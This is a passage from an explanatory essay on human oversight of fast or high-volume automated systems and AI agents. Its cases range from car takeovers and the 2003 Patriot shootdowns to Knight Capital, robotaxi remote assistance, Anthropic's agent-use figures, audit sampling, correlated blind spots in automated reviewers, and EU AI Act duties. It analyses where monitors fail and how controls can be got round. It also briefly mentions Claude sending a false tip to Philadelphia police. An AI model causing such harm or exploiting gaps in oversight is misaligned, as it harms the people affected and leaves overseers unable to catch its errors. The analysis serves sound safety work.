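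Measured takeover time also depends on what counts as taking over. Liang and colleagues measure up to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually identify by the driver turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%. They chose this over the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel, because people do that almost by reflex and the time it takes hardly varies with the situation.

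Even a deliberate input doesn't show that the driver has regained situation awareness. In a 2017 laboratory study, Zhenji Lu and colleagues showed 34 people traffic videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and judge their speeds. Participants' placement of the cars stopped improving once the videos reached about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Liang and colleagues report that drivers had low situation awareness with a 7-second budget, and *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds of warning.

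A driver can therefore be steering several seconds before she knows what is around her. She may brake hard or swerve into a lane she has not checked, and in an experiment that measures only speed, this would count as a good response. Zhang and colleagues warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because drivers respond fastest in the most urgent situations.

Longer warnings help only up to a point, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended warning times left an average of 6 seconds after drivers had taken over, more than twice the takeover time.

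Real cars can give drivers far too little time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations that their lane-keeping systems could not handle. The takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. A driver who waited for the request would have almost no chance of keeping the car in its lane, so she would have to notice the problem before the request came.

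### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system, much of it as an Army psychologist. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another.

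Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. The computer of a nearby Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic challenge that triggers an automatic reply from friendly aircraft. It received no reply, probably because the Tornado's reply equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. The Patriot crew fired and killed both people on board.

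The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), though people often describe them as having had only seconds. A minute is more than twenty times as long as the average driver needs to take over a car, and would have been ample if they had only needed to press a button. But they had few ways to find out what the object was. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for a second kind of electronic challenge. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have.

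The crew's training also discouraged them from using the minute to look for evidence. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. The Army's own investigators criticised its reliance on rote drills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their situation awareness skills had "atrophied". The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

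If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. Waiting would have been the right intervention, but it might have killed the crew if the object had been a real missile.

Patriot's record over the whole campaign made it easy to trust. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft and nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, almost certainly destroying eight and probably the ninth. US batteries also fired at two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights. But those two made up 18% of the 11 engagements, because friendly aircraft so greatly outnumbered missiles.

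### A second look that failed

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to check before it fired again. They left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to interference between radars. The officer coordinating the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant for them to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

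A second battery had seemed to confirm the threat by making the same misidentification seconds after the first, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Two matching reports are much weaker evidence if the same interference or software can mislead both batteries, but an officer with little time could easily take them as strong evidence.

The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific shot. This prevented further mistakes, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to get approval. Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule never stopped a crew from intercepting one.

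The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, although it accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. Hawley also supports a high level of automation against such attacks, but he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He argues that if the crew has too little training, the system is in practice fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

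### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The US trading firm Knight Capital had much more time to respond on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight had installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to the stock market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held Power Peg, an old program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so the old program started running on that server. Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough, so the program kept sending orders.

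The system turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes, although it did not know the total until it had closed them.

Senior staff noticed a large position building up as soon as the market opened, so they spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand the problem. The account they were looking at combined trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool did not show the account's limit or raise an alert, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

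The failure came from an update that had missed one of the eight servers. The latest change is usually a sensible thing to suspect, but one attempted repair made matters worse. Staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This left Power Peg on all eight, and further orders switched it on on those seven too.

Starting at about 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Someone who understood them would have had almost an hour and a half to prevent the first bad trade. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

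The staff could also have disconnected the system from the market without knowing what was wrong, but the SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to do this. If they had disconnected it first, their wrong guess about the cause would not have added to the losses.

### Whether anyone can oversee a faster system

These cases suggest a pessimistic argument that nobody can oversee a system this fast, because a person would have to judge each action before it takes effect. Even a simple judgment takes a second or more, and understanding an unfamiliar situation takes much longer. Knight's system made almost 1,500 trades a second. Checking them all at one per second, day and night, would have taken a person 46 days.

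Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made up of several interacting models or agents. But oversight doesn't have to mean judging every action in advance, and people control many things without doing so. A bank customer who sets a daily withdrawal limit of $300 restricts what a thief can do with her card, even if she is asleep when the thief uses it.

Organisations can set limits that automatically stop a system. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares built up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have stopped the system within about a second if they had all gone through that account. An SEC rule already required brokers to block further orders once their total exposure reached a set limit. Knight's $12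 million settlement was the first enforcement action under that rule, according to the SEC (2013).

Another possibility is to pause the system automatically when something unusual happens. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading for five seconds in a widely traded contract based on the S&P 500 share index. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The halt was too short for anyone to work out the cause, but it interrupted a process in which falling prices led to more selling, and it gave buyers time to return. It is hard to know how much the halt contributed to the recovery, and many individual shares went on falling after it.

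A pause is useful only if the system can stop safely. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car that gives a sleeping driver 30 seconds to take over, then stops by itself. Stopping is much safer than driving on with no one in control, but a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger. Similarly, a Patriot battery that pauses while a real missile approaches may be destroyed.

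An organisation can also delay actions that nobody can undo. An email program that holds each message for a minute gives the sender time to change her mind. The standby rule for Patriot launchers was a delay of this kind, but it failed because the step meant to prepare for firing also ended the delay. A safer design would have required a separate order to fire.

Finally, people can sometimes reverse an action after it has taken effect. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges cancelled trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those just before the plunge. But undoing a change is safe only if the earlier state was safe. Knight's staff returned seven servers to an earlier state that contained Power Peg.

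### The objection that limits catch only what someone foresaw

Somebody has to choose the limits, decide what triggers a pause, and work out which actions people can undo. The controls may not cover a danger that nobody thought of. On this view, automatic controls still depend on a person's understanding of the system, but whoever designs them needs that understanding in advance.

Knight's history supports this objection. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to produce real price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. These changes would have helped with a repeat of that accident, but they did nothing to stop Power Peg ten months later. Knight also had a limit on the prices of its orders, but it did not apply to orders that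 arrived before the market opened, which included all 212 orders behind the Power Peg loss.

People still need to understand the system, as the objection says, but it helps to understand it before something goes wrong. A designer can spend weeks on a limit, ask colleagues what she has missed, and test the limit on past failures. Knight's staff had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault while it was costing them about $10 million a minute.

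Some limits also require much less foresight than others, because a limit on the effects of a failure can work even if nobody foresaw the cause. To cap its total exposure, a firm needs to know how much it can afford to lose, but not whether the loss will come from old software, test data or a typing error.

Limiting the number of actions a system can take works best when harm builds up over many actions, and is much less useful when a single action does all the damage. Limiting the number of shots would not have saved the Tornado, because the first shot destroyed it. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police was likewise sent in a single form. In such cases, designers have to restrict where or when the system can act. The Defense Science Board, for example, recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would protect them even if their electronic identification failed. Someone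 still has to foresee that aircraft will need a corridor, and that an enemy might try to use it.

### Which of an agent's actions can wait

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions while its monitor reads about one of them, but not all actions need the same control. The following division is a suggestion based on the cases above.

| Kind of action | Example | Control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
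| Can wait for a person | Deleting an old database | Hold it until someone approves | People may approve by habit |
| Can be reversed | Editing a file that has saved versions | Allow it and keep a way back | Someone has to notice in time |
| Can only be bounded | Cutting off computers during a cyberattack | Limit its amount, speed or reach | Harm may stay within the limit |

Waiting often does little harm. If an agent finishes moving a database at two in the morning and the next step is to delete the original, it can wait until its monitor arrives at nine. The company pays for seven more hours of storage. If only actions that are hard to undo have to wait, the monitor is also less likely to approve them by habit.

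Reversible actions need no advance approval, but they can be undone only for a limited time. If an agent erases the addresses of customers who have not ordered for a year, and the company keeps backups for 30 days, a loss discovered on day 40 can no longer be reversed. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip after 81 days, so a company that relies on undoing an agent's mistakes may need to keep its records for months, and it needs to practise restoring them. Some effects remain even if the company restores everything. For example, it can take a private document off a public website, but people who have read it may still remember what it said.

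An agent that responds to cyberattacks cannot always wait for a person's approval, because an attacker may copy a company's data within minutes. Its monitor could let it disconnect up to five computers by itself, but never the ones that control medical equipment. She can reconnect the computers later, but she may not be able to repair the harm done while they were off, so the limits have to keep that harm tolerable.

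The choice of limit depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose a faulty customer-service agent pays one wrong refund of $40 every second. If the monitor takes three minutes to notice and stop it, the company loses $7,200. If the agent can pay no more than $2,000 an hour, it stops after 50 refunds, before the monitor has noticed. A limit of one refund a minute would reduce the loss to about $120 over the same three minutes, but might leave honest customers waiting for hours.

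A slower fault could cost more. Suppose proper refunds never exceed $1,500 an hour, and the agent pays another $400 an hour by mistake. The total always stays below the limit, so the company loses $9,600 a day until someone compares the refunds with the complaints. The limit protects the company before the monitor can respond, but she can't use it to identify which refunds are wrong.

An action can also move from one group to another. If an agent emails a colleague who reads the message the next morning, the monitor has all night to withdraw it, but if another agent acts on the email immediately, she has almost no time. Whoever assigns the controls therefore has to know what the agent is connected to, and check again when those connections change.

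## When there is more output than people can read

A monitor can fall behind even when she has plenty of time to check any single output. Suppose Maya also supervises an agent that answers customers' emails, and each reply waits an hour before it goes out. She can read a reply in two minutes, so she has time to stop any one bad reply. But the agent writes 2,000 replies a day, and reading them all would take her almost 67 hours. In an eight-hour day she can read 240, or 12%.

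Having too much to read needs different remedies from having too little time to react. Holding each reply for a week would give Maya more time for each one, but she would still read only 12% of them. Eight more colleagues could read the rest, but extra people would not help a driver who has half a second to take the wheel.

### How many systems one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of systems one person can supervise at once the *fan-out*. In the early 2000s, the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed estimating it from how long a system can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable (*neglect time*) and how long a person needs to get it working properly again (*interaction time*).

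fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each of Maya's coding agents can work for 20 minutes before it needs her, and she takes five minutes to review its work and give it the next task. Her fan-out is 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5. While one agent works, she can spend five minutes on each of the other four, then return to the first as it stops.

She could manage five at most, because the formula assumes the agents need her one after another. If three stop at once, the third waits ten minutes. She also has to remember what each agent was doing. If that takes two minutes each time, her interaction time is seven minutes and her fan-out drops to just under four. In a 2008 study of one operator controlling several simulated drones, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell included the time drones spent waiting for the operator, including time when the operator hadn't noticed they needed attention. This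 lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could handle by up to 67%.

The formula estimates how many systems a person can keep running, not how well she checks them. If Maya cuts her reviews from five minutes to one, her fan-out rises from 5 to 21, but she will probably miss more silent defects.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies employ people who help the cars from a distance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars for each assistant. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule.

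For a fan-out of 43, a car's neglect time has to be 42 times its interaction time. If an average request took 30 seconds, each car would have to drive for 21 minutes between requests. But 43 is only a staffing ratio, and some of the cars are parked at any moment, while the assistants presumably spend part of their shifts waiting for a request.

Waymo's other figures give a firmer limit. With seventy assistants on duty at all times, Waymo has 11,760 hours of their work a week for more than 400,000 rides. Even if the assistants were never idle, they would have less than two minutes on average for each ride.

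Calculating the actual fan-out would require knowing how often the cars ask for help and how long each request takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a 2026 investigation in which all seven companies questioned, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to say how often their assistants intervene.

Unlike the operator in Tempe, Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a specific question, an assistant answers it, and the car can accept or reject the advice. One person can therefore cover many cars, but only if each car detects when it needs help. If a car misjudges a situation without any sign of uncertainty, it won't send a question, and no assistant will be watching to notice the mistake.

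Asking for help doesn't guarantee a good result either. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The companies told the office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

Many cars can also need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and Waymo cars sent so many requests for confirmation at the dark junctions that a backlog formed. Some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. An average of 43 cars per assistant is a poor guide to the workload on a day like that. Several companies design their cars to enter a safe state, typically by pulling over, if the cars cannot reach an assistant in time. This is less dangerous than driving on without an answer, but it can leave many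 cars at the side of the road.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

The most detailed figures on how much agents produce come from Anthropic, which makes them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's own staff. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), the study combined personnel records, logs of agent use, calendars, internal messages and the scorecards that managers fill in after job interviews, as well as interviews with 17 employees.

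By August 2026, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. This figure excludes agents that run entirely on their own. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisation.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything her agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives their estimates for four groups of departments. The right-hand column compares each estimate with a 40-hour week.

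| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Reading a week of her agents' output would take an engineer 424 hours. A week has 168, so she would get through less than half of it even if she read day and night. The estimate assumes about 6.4 million words of output and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Much of the output may not need reading, such as early drafts that an agent later replaced. But 250 words a minute is a normal speed for prose, and checking a program for errors takes far longer than reading it once.

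The study found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that agents spent 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. This could happen when someone runs more agents than their fan-out allows. If Maya ran 20 agents instead of five, she would need 100 minutes to attend to each one once, so each agent would work for 20 minutes and spend the other 80 waiting for her or dealing with her. But agents also wait while their user is at lunch or in a meeting, so the figure doesn't show that Anthropic's staff run 20 agents each.

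Employees now spend more of their time managing agents, which the study calls "meta-work". Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions, and Hochstein notes that it was highest in the infrastructure department, at 29%. Some employees write specifications for groups of agents or review agents' performance. Others have built an agent to sort requests from other agents. One engineer explained the need for this by comparing agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a cut finger.

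Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex software, sees this as an example of an old finding that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. He also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An agent that sits idle overnight costs a company little. If managers treat idle time as waste, employees may feel pressure to reduce it by approving work faster.

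There is some evidence that the extra output is not obviously worse. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters went on to add much more code, and engineers deleted or reversed agents' code about as often as code that people had written. However, people only reverse code when they notice a problem, so these rates would miss defects that nobody has noticed. The engineers also weren't assigned at random to use agents.

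Other companies may be quite different. Anthropic's employees use a product they helped build, and one of them described "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers 66 interviews about AI at 58 other companies. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI, which suggests that some of the same changes are happening there. But all 58 companies were Claude customers, and a hospital with one radiology tool has far less than 424 hours of reading a week for each doctor.

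### What a sample can reveal

If a monitor can't read everything, she can read a random sample. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is faulty and she recognises every fault she reads. The probability that a sample of n outputs contains at least one fault is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If she reads 100 outputs, she has about a 10% chance of finding a fault. If she reads 1,000, the chance is 63%, and to reach 95% she has to read about 3,000. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours. She would need to read about the same number whether the agent produced 100,000 outputs or 100 million.

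Real monitors miss some of the faults they read. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 39% of silent defects. A monitor who recognised faults at that rate would need to read about 7,700 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding one.

Sampling is useful for estimating how common faults are, but it removes very few of them. If an agent produces a million outputs and 1,000 are faulty, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three of the faults and miss the rest. The estimate is also rough. If the fault rate doubled, the monitor would expect to find six faults, but she would find six or more about 8% of the time even if the rate had stayed the same.

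Maya is much more likely to find a fault if she knows where faults tend to occur. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes to a company's software in a week. Ten are faulty, and eight of those are among the 500 changes that affect payments. If Maya reads 100 changes chosen at random from all 10,000, she has about a 10% chance of finding at least one fault. Choosing the 100 at random from the payment changes raises her chance to about 83%.

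This depends on her being right about payments. If the faults were all somewhere else, she could read payment changes for a year and conclude that the agent never makes mistakes. She can guard against this by choosing part of her sample at random from everything the agent does.

### How people choose where to look

Developers seem to choose what to check mainly by how much is at stake and how suspicious the output looks. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues read and approved every line an agent wrote for software that other teams relied on. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, as long as the prototype doesn't later become part of the real product.

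Developers also looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as an agent taking unusually long or a conversation running to many turns. They skimmed the agent's summary of its changes, or the names of the functions it had written, and looked more closely if something seemed odd. Skimming saves a lot of reading, but it works only for faults visible on the surface. It would probably have missed the fault in the billing program that ignored refunds in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

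Some of their shortcuts led them to do the least checking in the areas they knew least about. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He thought the code "looked legit", but he admitted that he was no judge of Go. He had reviewed every line, so his problem was a lack of knowledge, not the amount of code.

These interviews covered only 17 people, 12 of them at one company. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, but gives much less detail about why people acted as they did. New users of Claude Code let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared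 with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This may well be right, but the figures also fit other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and the product's default settings at the time pushed beginners towards manual approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, arguing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

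The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. In 32% of cases users wanted to supply missing technical information or correct the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had enough help to continue alone. The number of interruptions therefore isn't a reliable measure of how many mistakes people catch or whether they are still paying attention. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

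People seem to be less involved in agents' work when the task is more complex. In a sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones. An AI model classified the actions, and it tended to overestimate human involvement. One likely reason for the gap is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

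### The case for automated reviewers

If people can read only 1% of what their agents produce, they can leave the other 99% unread or have software read it. An automated reviewer can read everything and doesn't lose concentration. Anthropic's reviewer also caught far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 testers did. One view is that people should therefore stop trying to read ordinary output and concentrate on plans, exceptions and audits.

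Reviewing plans is worth a person's time because one plan can cover dozens of actions. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent sets out what it intends to do, and the user can edit the plan before approving it. Anthropic finds that users most want to exercise judgment on the overall strategy. But the agent may not follow the plan, and this is harder for the user to check if the agent gives parts of the task to other agents.

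Exceptions are the cases that an automated reviewer flags or that an agent raises itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. As with robotaxis, asking helps only if the agent recognises that it is unsure. An audit is a check of unflagged output, usually a random sample.

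Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and Maya can check 100. If she picks them at random, she will find about one harmful action every ten days. If an automated reviewer first flags 90% of the harmful actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones, she will have nine harmful actions and about 40 harmless ones to check, which leaves time to audit about 51 of the actions it didn't flag. If she judges the flagged actions correctly, only one harmful action a day will get through, instead of almost all ten.

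Her job also becomes easier to do well. About 1 in 5 of the flagged actions is harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 before, and people are better at finding things that are less rare. The flagged actions have to wait for her, so the arrangement suits actions that can be delayed. For actions that can't be delayed, the company still needs to set limits in advance.

### When reviewers share blind spots

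The company might add a second automated reviewer to catch what the first one misses. If the second also missed 10% of harmful actions, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, only 1% would get past both, or one harmful action every ten days. But if a similar training process produced both reviewers, the second might miss 80% of the actions that the first one missed. Eight harmful actions would then get through every ten days, compared with ten if the company used only the first reviewer.

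There is good evidence that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In a 2025 study, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared many language models' answers to test questions. On one popular set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. These were exam-style questions, so the figure may not apply to reviewing an agent's actions, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a second model gives an independent opinion.

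People readily treat agreement between agents as a sign that the result is right. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident in the result if they produced similar reports. But the agents would also agree if both had misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, much as two Patriot batteries reported the same non-existent missile.

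A company can reduce the overlap by using checks that work in different ways. For the billing program, a script could add up the charges, subtract the refunds and compare the total with the agent's. The script can't check whether a plan is sensible, but a convincing explanation won't change its result. A reviewer with access to different information from the agent can also help, because if both read the same misleading file, the reviewer might approve the mistake that the file caused.

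A human reviewer may also know something that the software doesn't, as Maya did when she refused the change to the settings file.

### Checking the automated reviewer

Someone also has to notice if the automated reviewer stops working properly, but the fewer mistakes it makes, the harder they are to measure by random sampling. In the example, Maya audits 51 of the roughly 9,950 actions that the reviewer allows each day, and only one of those 9,950 is harmful. She would need about 585 working days, or two and a half years, to have a 95% chance of finding even one harmful action.

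Suppose an update makes the reviewer miss half of the harmful actions instead of a tenth. Five would then get through each day instead of one, but Maya would still need about six months of audits to have a 95% chance of finding even one of them. She would probably not notice the change from the number of flagged actions, which would fall only from about 49 a day to about 45.

Planted faults would reveal the problem much faster. If the company inserted five harmless copies of dangerous actions each day, the reviewer would normally flag 22 or 23 of the 25 in a working week. After the update it would flag about 12, so the company would know within days that something had changed.

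A company can also use a second automated reviewer to check the first, and a third to check the second. It can stop adding reviewers once a person can check what remains, for instance by testing the last reviewer on planted faults. But each layer is another system that somebody has to understand, update and repair. Part of the growth in meta-work at Anthropic comes from building tools of this kind, so handing the reading to automated reviewers saves people less time than it first appears.

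### Losing touch with ordinary work

A monitor who sees only exceptions may forget what ordinary output looks like, or never learn. If Maya judged the agents by the actions flagged for her, she would think that almost a fifth of what they do is harmful, when the real figure is 1 in 1,000. She would also have trouble recognising a change that is not obviously wrong. An agent might start reading twice as many customer records without breaking any rule, and only someone who knew the usual number would wonder why.

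The developers in the interviews already felt distant from their code. One said that his understanding of agent-written code was "very surface level", and that he had struggled to change even a font size. Others planned an agent's work around what they knew it usually got wrong and what it almost always got right. Someone who stops reading ordinary output would gradually lose that knowledge.

Maya's daily audit of 51 ordinary actions is therefore worth doing even though she will almost never find a harmful one. She could learn from it by guessing what the agent did in each case before she looks, as she does with the standard tasks after a model update. She might also follow one task from beginning to end each week, because 51 unrelated actions would not show her how one step leads to the next. If she finds nothing harmful for months, her manager may be tempted to cancel the audit to save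 time, which is easy to measure. Her loss of familiarity with ordinary actions might not become apparent until she encounters an unusual failure and has nothing to compare it with.

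## Authority, responsibility and the law

How well a person monitors an AI agent depends partly on what her organisation lets her do, what it rewards, and whom it blames when something goes wrong. If Maya's manager cancels her daily audit, she will oversee the agent less well, although neither she nor the agent has changed.

### Competence, authority and liability

Suppose Ines is a caseworker in a city's housing benefit office. An AI tool reads each application and recommends whether to grant it, and Ines makes the final decision. Her job description says she is "responsible for the tool's decisions". This could mean that she is competent to judge them, that she has the authority to stop them, or that she is liable if they cause harm.

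Ines is competent if she can tell when the tool has misread a tenancy agreement. She has authority if she may act on what she sees and the office will respect her decision. She might be allowed to reverse a single refusal but not to suspend the tool when it misreads every agreement from the same landlord. She is liable if she has to answer for the harm, for instance by facing discipline, a lawsuit or prosecution.

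The power to stop a tool, the ability to tell whether it is working, and liability for its errors often belong to different people. The head of the office can switch the tool off but may be unable to tell whether it is working. The supplier may have to pay for a defect without having seen an application. Ines is in the worst position if she is liable for a pattern of errors that she could neither detect from single cases nor stop.

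Monitors also need authority they can use under pressure. Knight Capital's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect their system. By contrast, any Toyota assembly worker who sees a defect can pull a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if the problem isn't fixed in time. The worker doesn't have to prove first that the defect is serious.

### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

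One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls, who had no training in flying by hand at that altitude, pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Many accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argues that these accounts gave too little weight to how automation had shaped the pilots' skills and their understanding of the situation.

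The pilots did make serious mistakes, so the term doesn't settle how much blame they deserve, which depends on how much control they had. The Tempe crash is a mixed case, because Uber and the operator who was prosecuted could both have done more to prevent it. Monitors can also shift blame onto the machine. If Ines refuses an applicant she dislikes, she can say the tool recommended it.

The EU's 2024 product liability directive, which will cover software sold after 9 December 2026, keeps a manufacturer fully liable to an injured person even if a third party contributed to the harm. A patient could claim compensation from the maker of a defective radiology tool even if the radiologist should have noticed a bleed that the tool missed. The directive covers injuries and damaged property, so it would not help someone if Ines's office wrongly refused them housing benefit.

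### What the EU AI Act asks of monitors

The AI Act places its duties on organisations, not on the monitor herself. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses it professionally. Article 14, which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reproduce in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can:

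- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The list covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. But the system only has to *enable* a monitor to understand it, "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could comply even if a particular monitor understands very little. The list also does not mention the other software the AI system is connected to. Tom, who understood his coding agent but not the program that copied its settings file, could have done everything on the list.

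Under Article 14, oversight should address in particular the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and cybersecurity. The monitor therefore has to deal with the faults the engineers could not fix, likely including those that are hardest to notice.

The deployer's main duty, set out in Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act thus treats competence and authority separately, but it doesn't specify how much authority is necessary. Ines can reverse single decisions, but it is unclear whether she must also be able to suspend the tool. Recital 73, an explanatory passage that DATUREX reproduces, adds that systems should include ways to help a monitor decide "if, when and how to intervene".

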